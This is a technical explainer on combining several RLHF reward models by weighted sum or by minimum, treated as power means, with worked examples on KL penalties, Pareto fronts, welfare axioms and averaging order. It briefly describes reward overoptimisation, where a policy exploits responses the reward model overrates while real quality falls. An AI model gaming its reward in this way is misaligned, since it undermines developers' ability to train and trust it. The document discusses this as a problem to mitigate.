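# Weighted-sum and worst-case aggregation of reward models: what p = 1 and p = −∞ recover and why they differ

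## Several reward models and one model to train

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers in pairs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. Training then shifts the language model toward answers that score well. Developers often have several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, or one for each group of users. Two reward models can rank the same two answers in opposite orders, but training needs one score per answer, so developers need a rule for combining the scores. The two best-known rules are to take the weighted sum of the scores or to take the lowest score. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) treats both as members of one family of averages, the power means, with exponents p = 1 and p = −∞ respectively.

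### From comparisons to scores

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT, using three steps that have since become standard. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. In the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to a prompt, giving up to 36 pairwise comparisons, and the team fitted a reward model to those comparisons. In the third, the language model answered another set of prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) made high-scoring answers more probable.

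People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times bigger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the same three steps the standard pipeline, but adds that production teams rarely run them just once, since they keep updating both the comparisons and the reward models.

The *policy* is the language model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces response y given prompt x. The *reference model*, π_ref, is the model that training starts from, usually the product of the first step.

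A comparison records only which response won. To get scores out of wins, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the chance of winning to a difference in score:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With equal scores, people should choose A 50% of the time; with a one-point lead for A, 73%; and with a two-point lead, 88%. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the predicted percentages with human choices and found a close match for a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons alone. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident.

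Only the gap r(A) − r(B) appears in the formula, so adding five points to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons can therefore determine differences in reward but not a zero point, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Any such convention works for a single reward model, but we can't say which of two models gave the lower score until we fix both zeros.

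Bradley–Terry in this form also assumes that everyone shares one reward function. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the formula treats their disagreements as noise. Some of the disagreement surely is noise from tired labellers or near-ties, but some may come from people wanting different things, which a single score per response cannot represent.

### Expected reward minus a penalty

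The third step of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero if the policy matches the reference model, and large if the policy often gives responses that the reference model almost never gives. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of KL. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two main reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from, and an unpenalised policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason matters more here because it leads to *overoptimisation*, in which a policy under enough pressure finds responses that the reward model overrates, and its score keeps rising while quality falls.

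For a single reward the best policy has an exact formula:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": divide by Z(x), the sum of the right-hand side over all responses, and the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Call the policy in the formula π* and solve for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). Put this into the objective and, for any policy π, the objective turns into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so nothing beats π*. (Adding five points to every response multiplies Z(x) by the same factor as everything else, and the policy stays put. The missing zero does no harm yet.)

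Take a prompt with just two possible responses. The reference model gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and B scores one point higher. The formula multiplies the odds of B against A, which start at one to four, by exp(1/β):

| β | Odds of B multiplied by | Probability of B in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 97% |

At β = 1 the policy still gives the worse response more often than the better one, because a one-point difference in reward is too small to offset the higher probability the reference model gives the worse response. As β shrinks toward 0, the probability of choosing the top-scoring response approaches 1. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

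Developers have used values far below those in the table. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) gives β as 0.01 for the two smaller chat models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Bai and colleagues used 0.001. Their policies typically stayed within a divergence of 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than a tenth of a point, and they thought it might be unnecessary. The reward scales differ, so these values are not strictly comparable. With β that small, the formula puts nearly all probability on the top-scoring response, but developers stop training well before the policy reaches that point. The formula therefore gives the direction of training, but how far the policy moves depends as much on when developers stop as on β.

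### Where several rewards come from

The rewards may measure different *objectives*. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers fully and clearly, while the other refuses and explains the legal risks. The first is more helpful, but the second is less harmful. Bai and colleagues found the same conflict in reward models. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other.

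Bai and colleagues fitted one reward model to both sets, with good results that improved as the models grew. More recent evidence against this approach comes from small models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. Of the test items that at least one of the two specialists (the models trained on only one kind of comparison) got right, the mixed model also got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a harsh standard, since two specialists with opposite leanings will together get most items right. But on several sets of deliberately misleading examples the figure was only about a quarter, which is hard to explain by the harsh standard alone.

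Meta trained Llama 2 with two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because it thought the tension between the two goals might make a single model less accurate. The safety score was used if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit risky content or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score was used. This rule is neither a sum nor a minimum, since a response to an untagged prompt that scores 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets the full 0.9. Separate rewards have since been used for many other objectives. *GDPO* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, proposes a training method specifically for pipelines with many rewards, each for a distinct preference.

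The rewards may instead belong to different groups of people. In an example from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Each pairwise comparison splits evenly across the population, so a pooled reward model (one fitted to the comparisons of all groups at once) gives all three responses the same score. The scores no longer show that B is a compromise, and chance may select A or C, which gives half the population a reward of 0. Fitting a separate reward model to each group recovers the lost information, but the plain average of the two rewards is still ½ for every response. Only a rule that depends on how the reward is distributed, such as choosing the response with the highest reward for the worse-off group, selects B.

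A problem can also have both several objectives and several groups. Xiong and Singh allow for groups that share reward functions, such as those for safety and helpfulness, but weight them differently.

Finally, several reward models may be *repeated estimates of one quantity*. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical comparisons and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Such a set is called an *ensemble*. All five models estimate the same quantity, so any disagreement among them reflects error rather than a difference in values.

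The average and the minimum mean different things depending on what the scores represent. Suppose a response gets 0.9 from one reward model and 0.1 from another, on comparable scales, so the average is 0.5 and the minimum is 0.1. If the scores measure helpfulness and harmlessness, the average lets a gain in one offset an equal loss in the other, while the minimum is the score on the weaker of the two. If the scores belong to two groups of people, the average is total welfare divided by the number of groups, though neither group gets 0.5, and the minimum is what the less satisfied group gets. If both scores estimate the same quantity, at least one is wrong. The average is then a best guess and the minimum a cautious one, and fairness is not at issue. An argument for either rule in one of these settings may therefore not hold in another.

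### Which policies are worth choosing between

With several rewards, there is no obvious way to rank every policy, but some policies are clearly worse than others. Suppose we plot four policies by average helpfulness on the horizontal axis and average harmlessness on the vertical axis, and they land at (9, 4), (6, 6), (3, 8) and (5, 5). Nobody who cares about these two scores should want the last policy, because the one at (6, 6) is better on both. A policy is *Pareto optimal* when no other policy improves one reward without lowering another, and the Pareto optimal policies together form the *Pareto front*. Among these four, the first three are Pareto optimal. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022), a thesis on reinforcement learning with several objectives, contains the same kind of chart, with Pareto optimal policies as black points and the rest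 as grey points.

The KL penalty penalizes movement away from the reference model, so a trained policy will usually stop short of the Pareto front. A fair comparison therefore uses policies at about the same distance from the reference model.

Pareto optimality rules out (5, 5) but does not rank the other three. Summing the two scores puts (9, 4) first, with 13, while ranking by the lower score puts (6, 6) first. Both rankings are defensible, and someone has to choose one before PPO can start.

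Researchers sometimes make that choice in their instructions to labellers. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because those were what they really cared about. In other cases, researchers set the weights explicitly. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, weights content at 0.5, format at 0.2, citation quality at 0.2 and use of search at 0.1. Content gets the largest weight because it carries the main signal.

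Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object to fixing such weights in advance. An engineer who does so is guessing what behaviour the weights will produce, and is also making a value judgement that belongs to the people the system will affect. Guessing is difficult with language models. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, observe that a user who thinks helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may set the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and still get a policy that doesn't behave as they intended. Hayes and colleagues would rather find all the possibly optimal policies first and let the decision makers examine them. With large language models, each of those policies can require a full training run, so most developers will see a handful at best, and before the first run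 they still have to decide which single number training should increase.

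## What the exponents p = 1 and p = −∞ recover

One candidate for that single number is a power mean of the rewards. Take m positive rewards r₁, …, r_m and positive weights α₁, …, α_m that add up to one. For any exponent p ≤ 1 other than zero, the power mean is

M_p(r) = (Σ αᵢ rᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the formula reduces to the weighted sum Σ αᵢ rᵢ. At p = 0 it would divide by zero, so we take the limit as p approaches zero. The logarithm of M_p is log(Σ αᵢ exp(p·log rᵢ))/p. For p close to zero, exp(p·log rᵢ) is close to 1 + p·log rᵢ, so log M_p tends to Σ αᵢ log rᵢ. M₀ is therefore the weighted geometric mean, the product of the rᵢ^αᵢ.

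Suppose a policy earns 0.9 on one reward and 0.3 on the other, with equal weights:

| p | Usual name | Power mean of 0.9 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | weighted sum | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | | 0.56 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 0.52 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 0.45 |
| −10 | | 0.32 |
| −∞ | minimum | 0.30 |

When the rewards belong to groups of people, economists call the rules at p = 1, 0 and −∞ utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare. Zhong and colleagues analyse RLHF under all three. In their example, a population is split between responses A and C, and response B is a compromise. The weighted sum (p = 1) scores all three at 0.5, but any exponent below 1 ranks B highest. At p = 0.5, B still scores 0.5, while A and C each score 0.25.

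The weighted sum (p = 1) and the minimum (p = −∞) are defined for any real rewards, but the general formula requires positive ones because fractional and negative powers can be undefined at zero or below. Raw reward-model scores are often negative, so a developer who wants an exponent between −∞ and 1 has to shift or rescale them first.

### Why the limit is the minimum

Let r_k be the lowest reward and let p be negative. Negative powers reverse order, so r_k^p is the largest of the powers. Their weighted average is therefore at most r_k^p. It is also at least α_k·r_k^p, which is one of its terms, the others being positive. Now raise everything to the power 1/p. That exponent is negative too, so the inequalities flip back:

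r_k ≤ M_p(r) ≤ r_k · (1/α_k)^(1/|p|)

As p goes to −∞, the exponent 1/|p| goes to zero and the factor on the right goes to one, so the mean converges to r_k.

The upper bound depends on the weights only through that factor, so they have no effect in the limit. At p = −∞, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give the same training objective as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The exception is a weight of exactly zero, which removes the reward altogether. A developer who wants safety to matter more than helpfulness under the minimum has to change the scale of the rewards.

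At finite exponents, the weights can still affect the mean even when p is very negative. If the lower reward in the example has a weight of 1%, the mean at p = −10 is 0.48, well above the 0.32 in the table. At p = −100 it is still about 0.31.

### What a small gain on each reward is worth

Training moves a policy in small steps, so what matters at each step is how much the mean rises when one reward rises slightly. Write the definition as M^p = Σ αᵢ rᵢᵖ and differentiate both sides with respect to rᵢ. This gives p·M^(p−1)·∂M/∂rᵢ = p·αᵢ·rᵢ^(p−1), and so

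∂M/∂rᵢ = αᵢ (rᵢ/M)^(p−1)

This is the marginal weight of reward i. When p is below 1, the exponent p − 1 is negative, so a reward below the mean counts for more than its nominal weight αᵢ and a reward above the mean counts for less.

In the example, the lower reward is a third of the higher one, so its marginal weight is 3^(1−p) times as large. The ratio is 1:1 at p = 1, 3:1 at p = 0, 9:1 at p = −1 and about 177,000:1 at p = −10. At p = −1, a policy that gives up 0.07 of the higher reward to gain 0.01 of the lower one still raises its mean. At p = −∞, the lower reward has a marginal weight of one and the higher reward has none.

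These ratios change during training. If the lower reward rises to match the higher one, rᵢ/M equals one for both rewards and the marginal weights return to the nominal ones for any finite p. Under the weighted sum, the exchange rate stays the same however unequal the rewards become.

The exponent can therefore change which policy wins. Compare the policy at (0.9, 0.3) with one at (0.5, 0.5), whose mean is 0.5 for every p. The unequal policy is ahead at p = 1 and slightly ahead at p = 0, but falls behind once p drops below about −0.26. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) warns that optimal policies in reinforcement learning can be highly sensitive to the choice of p. It proposes computing a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every exponent from −∞ to 1.

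### Training as getting closer to a target

A power mean of average rewards is awkward to train for when p is below 1, because it is not the average of any fixed per-response score. Xiong and Singh instead collect a policy's average rewards into an expected reward vector S(π), with one coordinate for each reward. They choose a level c and define the target set W as all vectors whose power mean is at least c. Training then reduces the straight-line distance from S(π) to W.

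With two rewards, W at p = 1 is the half-plane above a straight line. At p = −∞ it is the region above and to the right of the corner (c, c), and exponents in between give it a curved boundary. W is convex for every p ≤ 1, so it has a single point nearest to S(π). The direction from S(π) to that point has no negative coordinates, so it can serve as a set of weights. The training algorithm uses this to replace the power mean with a series of weighted-sum problems.

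We include the KL penalty by subtracting β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) from every coordinate of S(π). This lowers the minimum by the same amount, and also the weighted sum, since the weights add up to one. Xiong and Singh inconsistently drop β from their example for p = −∞ and from the bound in the theorem below, so a reader who took those lines literally might conclude that max-min training has no KL penalty. Because we subtract the penalty from every coordinate, the arguments that follow hold with or without it.

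**The weighted sum.** Xiong and Singh's Example 3.1 recovers classical multi-objective RLHF. At p = 1 the target is every vector z with Σ αᵢ zᵢ ≥ c. School geometry gives the distance from a point outside it:

distance = (c − Σ αᵢ Sᵢ(π)) / √(Σ αᵢ²)

Only the weighted sum varies here, so the policy with the smallest distance is the one with the largest weighted sum. This requires c to be at least as high as the largest weighted sum any policy can reach. If c is lower, several policies may already be inside the target at distance zero, and the distance can't be used to choose between them.

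With equal weights, the three Pareto optimal policies from the earlier chart, at (9, 4), (6, 6) and (3, 8), have weighted sums of 6.5, 6 and 5.5. With c = 7, their distances are 0.71, 1.41 and 2.12, so ranking them from smallest to largest distance gives the same order as ranking them from largest to smallest weighted sum. With c = 6, the policies at (9, 4) and (6, 6) both have distance zero, so they tie.

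At p = −∞ (Example 3.2), the aggregate is the minimum, so a vector belongs to the target set when every coordinate is at least c. The distance to the set is the square root of the sum of (c − Sᵢ(π))² over the coordinates that fall below c. With c = 7, the distances for the same three policies are 3, 1.41 and 4, so (6, 6) is closest, which matches the max-min rule.

Setting c too high does more harm here than at p = 1. With c = 20, the distances are 19.4, 19.8 and 20.8, and the closest policy is (9, 4), which has the largest sum but a minimum of only 4. This policy becomes the closest once c exceeds 12.5. When the target is far away, all policies lie in roughly the same direction from it, and their distances come to depend on the sum of the rewards. So "every reward at least c" matches the max-min rule only if c is near the highest minimum that a policy can reach, which here is 6.

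### How much a wrong target costs

Nobody knows that best level before training. Xiong and Singh's Theorem 3.3 limits the damage from guessing it wrong. Let c* be the highest power mean that any policy reaches, and let π_c be the policy whose reward vector is closest to the target set for level c. The theorem bounds the shortfall:

c* − M_p(S(π_c)) ≤ (√m + 1)·|c* − c|

For the weighted sum and the minimum, suppose first that c ≤ c*. Some policy then reaches the target, so the smallest distance is zero and π_c is also in the target. The mean of π_c is therefore at least c, so the shortfall is at most c* − c.

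Suppose c is too high by g = c − c*. Adding g to every coordinate of the best policy's reward vector raises both the weighted sum and the minimum by g, which puts the new vector in the target. The new vector is √m·g away from the old one, because m coordinates each change by g. Since π_c is the closest policy to the target, its reward vector is at most √m·g from some point in the target, where the mean is at least c. Neither the weighted sum nor the minimum can change by more than the distance moved, so the mean of π_c is at least c − √m·g, and its shortfall from c* is at most (√m − 1)·g.

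This bound is tighter than the theorem's. With two rewards and a target that is 0.1 too high, the theorem bounds the shortfall at 0.24, while the argument above bounds it at 0.04. At p = 1, a target that is too high causes no shortfall, as Example 3.1 implies.

Neither the proof nor the bound extends to every exponent between −∞ and 1. For example, suppose p = 0, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, there is no KL penalty, and the two possible responses have rewards (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The best policy gives the (1, 0) response 90% of the time and reaches a geometric mean of 0.574. If the target is 0.64, the closest policy gives the (1, 0) response every time and its geometric mean is zero, whereas the bound would limit the shortfall to 0.16.

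The mean no longer always changes at most as fast as the distance. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) analyzes how fast power means can change. For 0 ≤ p < 1, the marginal weight of a reward grows without limit as that reward approaches zero, so the loss can be large even when the distance is tiny. For negative exponents, the mean changes by at most (1/α_min)^(1/|p|) times the largest change in any reward, where α_min is the smallest weight. With two equal weights, that factor is 2 at p = −1 and 1.07 at p = −10, so very negative exponents behave almost like the minimum. Someone training at p = 0 or p = 0.5 should check the power mean itself and not rely on the distance alone.

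### Why power means and not some other family

Plenty of formulas run from an average to a minimum. The case for this one comes from welfare economics, where it rests on a list of axioms, conditions that any reasonable way of combining people's welfare ought to meet. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, appeal to such axioms when they recommend power means for language models. Cousins gives a version with weights, in which each group i has a welfare level (here, its reward) and a share of the population αᵢ. In plain words, the axioms are:

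- If every reward is positive, raising any one of them raises the aggregate (strict monotonicity).
- Relabelling the groups along with their weights changes nothing, and neither does splitting a group into two parts with the same reward and the same total weight.
- The aggregate has no sudden jumps.
- If a group gets the same reward under two options, the size of that reward has no effect on which option ranks higher (independence of unconcerned agents).
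- Doubling every reward doubles the aggregate, and likewise for any other factor.
- If every reward is 1, the aggregate is 1.
- Moving some small amount from the best-off group to the worst-off group, adjusted for their weights, does not lower the aggregate (the weak transfer principle).

The conditions on independence, monotonicity, continuity and relabelling force the aggregate into the form F(Σ αᵢ f(rᵢ)), where F and f are increasing functions. The doubling condition then restricts f to essentially a power or a logarithm, so the aggregate is a power mean with a finite exponent. The transfer principle rules out exponents above 1. At p = 2, for example, the mean of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.67, and evening them out to 0.6 each would lower the mean to 0.6.

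The theorem covers every finite p up to 1, so the weighted sum satisfies all the axioms but the minimum does not. Raising the higher reward in (0.3, 0.9) to 0.95 leaves the minimum at 0.3, which violates strict monotonicity. The minimum also violates independence, because its ranking of two options can depend on a reward that is the same in both. It ties (0.3, 0.5) with (0.3, 0.9), but raising the first reward to 0.7 in both gives minimums of 0.5 and 0.7. The max-min rule is a limit of rules that satisfy the axioms, which justifies it less strongly than satisfying them would.

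Cousins also considers stricter axioms, some of which exclude the weighted sum. One requires that some small transfer from the best-off to the worst-off strictly raise the aggregate. No transfer changes a weighted sum, so p = 1 violates this axiom. Requiring every transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one to strictly raise the aggregate, provided it doesn't reverse their order, excludes the minimum as well. For example, with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, a small transfer from the highest to the middle leaves the minimum at 0.2.

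Another axiom requires the aggregate to stay finite when one reward grows without limit, which means p must be negative. With the other reward fixed at 0.3 and equal weights, the mean at p = −1 can never exceed 0.6, while the weighted sum has no ceiling. Cousins is thinking of Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined being who gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to hand them all over. In RLHF, a score that grows without limit is more likely to be a sign of overoptimisation, so the ceiling is useful there too. The drawback of a negative exponent, and of p = 0, is that a single reward of zero makes the whole mean zero, whatever the other rewards are.

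The axioms are about the welfare of groups, so for someone training a language model they are most convincing when each reward belongs to a group. The transfer principle is much less convincing if the rewards are helpfulness and safety, since nobody is treated unfairly when a response is more helpful than it is safe. It is not convincing at all for an ensemble of reward models.

The doubling axiom has a different problem. It assumes that a reward of zero means something, and pairwise comparisons don't determine a zero. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use another axiom in its place, translation independence, under which adding the same constant to every reward leaves the ranking of options unchanged. This leads to a different family:

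A_a(r) = (1/a) · log((1/N) Σ exp(a·rᵢ))

Here N is the number of people and a replaces p. The plain average is now at a = 0, and the minimum is again the limit as a → −∞. The two families are closely related, because exp(A_a) is the equal-weight power mean with exponent a of the values exp(rᵢ).

In practice, the two families differ in their marginal weights, which depend on the ratio of two rewards in a power mean and on their difference in Park and colleagues' family. For rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, Park and colleagues' family weights the lower reward exp(−0.6·a) times as much as the higher one, which is 1.8 times at a = −1, compared with 9 times for the power mean at p = −1. Both families have the equally weighted sum and the minimum as their ends, and they differ only in between. So only someone choosing an intermediate exponent has to decide whether ratios or differences of reward are the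 meaningful quantity.

### Ties under the minimum

The minimum is not strictly monotonic, which affects training. Suppose one policy scores (0.5, 0.5) and another scores (0.5, 0.9). The second is better, but both have a minimum of 0.5, so the max-min rule ranks them equally and training may settle on the worse one.

A policy that maximises the minimum reward is always *weakly Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy improves every reward at once, because such a policy would also have a higher minimum. Full Pareto optimality also requires that no other policy improves one reward without lowering any other, and the policy at (0.5, 0.5) doesn't meet this condition. With a finite exponent and positive weights and rewards, improving one reward while the rest stay the same always raises the mean, so a policy with the highest mean is Pareto optimal.

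The standard repair is the *leximin* rule, which compares the lowest rewards first and breaks ties by the second lowest, then the third lowest, and so on. Under leximin, (0.5, 0.9) beats (0.5, 0.5), and a leximin winner is always Pareto optimal. If another policy raised one of the winner's rewards and lowered none, its rewards, sorted from lowest to highest, would be at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. Leximin would then have ranked it above the winner.

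The limiting value of Park and colleagues' family is the minimum, so a developer who trains on it gets no tie-breaking. They describe the limit as a leximin-based rule, which is true of the ranking at very negative finite values of a, where ties in the minimum are broken as leximin would break them.

With β above zero, the KL-penalised max-min objective has a single best policy. The penalty breaks ties in favour of the policy closest to the reference model, which may not help the other rewards. Suppose every possible response to a prompt gets 0.5 for safety and between 0.6 and 0.9 for helpfulness. The minimum is 0.5 for every policy, so the best policy under the penalty is the reference model itself, and the prompt provides no training signal for helpfulness.

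Leximin would improve helpfulness in that case, but it only helps when the lowest rewards are exactly equal. The policies (0.501, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) tie at a minimum of 0.5, so leximin compares their higher rewards and correctly ranks the second policy first. If the first policy is changed to (0.501, 0.501), leximin ranks it first, giving up 0.399 on one reward to gain 0.001 on the other. Average rewards estimated from a sample of responses will seldom tie exactly, so in practice leximin will mostly behave like the plain minimum. A large negative exponent also gives some credit for raising the higher reward. At p = −10, moving from (0.5, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.9) raises the mean by about 0.008, which is enough to break a tie but may be too little to outweigh the KL penalty.

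## Before training: reward scales and where the minimum is taken

Before training, developers have to choose a zero point and a unit for each reward and decide where to take the minimum. They can average each reward over the policy's responses and then take the lowest average, as this report has mostly done so far, or take the lowest score for each response and then average those scores. At p = 1, the zero points and the order of averaging and combining rewards don't affect which policy wins, and changing a unit is equivalent to changing a weight. At p = −∞, any of these choices can change which policy wins.

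### Averaging first or last

The two orders are

minimum of expected rewards = minᵢ E[rᵢ(x,y)]

expected minimum = E[minᵢ rᵢ(x,y)]

where E averages over prompts x and over the policy's responses y. For a weighted sum the corresponding expressions are Σ αᵢ E[rᵢ] and E[Σ αᵢ rᵢ]. These are equal, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the two orders "scalarised expected return" and "expected scalarised return". Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, gives the equality for weighted sums and warns that it generally fails for non-linear rules.

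Taking the minimum for each response and then averaging can give a different result from averaging each reward and then taking the minimum. A response's lowest score is no higher than its score on any particular reward, so the expected minimum can't exceed the lowest average reward. The two are equal only if the same reward is lowest for every response the policy gives. For example, a developer can ignore the order if safety scores are always below helpfulness scores, but not if some responses score lowest on safety and others on helpfulness.

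Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with these scores from two reward models:

| Response | First reward | Second reward | Equal-weight sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Without a KL penalty, the best policy for the weighted sum always gives A, and the best policy for the expected minimum always gives B. The best policy for the minimum of expected rewards gives A half the time and C half the time, which averages 0.55 on both rewards and beats B's 0.5.

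No policy can raise the lower of its two average rewards above 0.55. With weights of 7/16 on the first reward and 9/16 on the second, A and C each have a weighted sum of 0.55 and B has 0.5, so no policy can have a weighted sum above 0.55. A policy's lower average can't exceed its weighted sum.

Now add a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each response a third of the time:

| Training objective | Probability of A, B, C | Expected rewards | Expected minimum |
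|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.70, 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Expected minimum | 0.05, 0.94, 0.02 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Minimum of expected rewards | 0.38, 0.23, 0.38 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.23 |

The first two rows follow from the formula for a single reward, since the weighted sum and the lowest score are both fixed scores for each response. The third objective has no such score in advance, because which average is lowest depends on the policy. Here, training on the weighted sum with weights 7/16 and 9/16 gives the optimal policy for the third objective. These are the *hardest weights*, those for which the best achievable weighted sum is smallest. Training on them makes A and C equally likely, so the two averages are equal and the minimum equals the weighted sum. Any other policy has a lower weighted sum after the penalty, and its minimum is no higher than its weighted sum.

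The last policy has the highest minimum of expected rewards, but 77% of its responses score 0.2 or less on one reward, compared with 67% for the reference model, 79% for the weighted sum and 6% for the expected minimum. So a developer who adopts "the worst-case rule" to get rid of lopsided responses can end up with as many as before if they take the minimum after averaging.

(The same β doesn't take the three policies equally far from the reference model. Their KL divergences are 0.12, 0.82 and 0.02, and the second is largest because the lowest scores of the three responses differ more than their weighted sums do.)

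### Which order fits which rewards

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a rule of thumb, repeated in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024), to average before combining the rewards when "the policy will be used many times and return accumulates across episodes", and to combine first otherwise. The survey illustrates this with two policies. One earns one and a half times as much as the other on both objectives in the long run, but its combined return in any single episode is zero. It is the better policy if returns add up across episodes and the worse one if each episode is judged on its own.

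*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives more everyday cases. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use, throughput and delay, so it can average first. A patient goes through a treatment once, so a good average over other patients is little help if their own treatment goes badly.

People use a language model millions of times, which meets the first half of the survey's condition. It is harder to say whether the rewards accumulate. If they belong to two groups of users, each group gets many good answers and many bad ones under the half-and-half policy, and is better off than with B if the good answers make up for the bad. That is plausible for recipe suggestions but much less so for medical advice. If the rewards are helpfulness and safety, a harmless answer to one user does not undo a dangerous answer to another, which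 favours taking the minimum for each response.

For an ensemble, averaging each model's scores over responses before taking the minimum can hide the errors that the minimum is meant to guard against. Suppose the two scores in the example estimate the same quantity, and the lower one is always correct. Then A and C are both poor responses, with A overrated by the first model and C by the second. The half-and-half policy averages 0.55 under both models, but its true quality is 0.15. The expected minimum uses the correct score for each response, so it favors B, whose true quality is 0.5.

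Sometimes neither order is enough. Mertens and colleagues consider a company that assigns three employees to tasks involving toxic substances. Exposure can harm someone through a large dose in a day, a moderate total over a month, or a low average over years. They found that optimising for different timescales gave different schedules, and that considering all three together gave different ones again. Similar timescales for a language model are one response, one conversation and everything a user ever asks. A developer worried about several of them would need more than one minimum.

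Published methods differ in whether they average or take the minimum first, and the name "max-min" is no guide to which. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) averages first. It computes each group's expected reward over prompts and responses and maximises the lowest, less a KL penalty. A group can therefore do badly on one kind of prompt as long as it does well enough on others. Coste and colleagues take the lowest score for each prompt–response pair first, which gives the expected minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also combines an ensemble's scores response by response.

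In their introduction, Xiong and Singh define the aggregate as a power mean of the rewards of each response. But their target set contains vectors of average rewards, so their algorithm averages the rewards before aggregating them. The two definitions give the same problem at p = 1, but generally not at lower exponents.

Xiong and Singh score every method by how far its average rewards are from the target. However, one of their baselines trains on the power mean of each response's rewards at p = 0.5, and another, for several groups, trains on a minimum taken for each response. Both baselines therefore train for a different quantity from the one they are scored on, which would put them at a disadvantage even if their training worked perfectly.

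### What a change of zero or unit does

Comparisons don't determine a zero point, so a reward model's scores for prompt x may all include an arbitrary constant C(x), which can differ between prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if the members of an ensemble have different constants, the minimum and median of their scores are "meaningless".

In a weighted sum the constants do no harm. If reward i has the constant Cᵢ(x), the sum becomes

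Σ αᵢ (rᵢ(x,y) + Cᵢ(x)) = Σ αᵢ rᵢ(x,y) + Σ αᵢ Cᵢ(x)

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt. It adds an equal amount to every policy's objective, so it doesn't change which policy is best, with or without a KL penalty.

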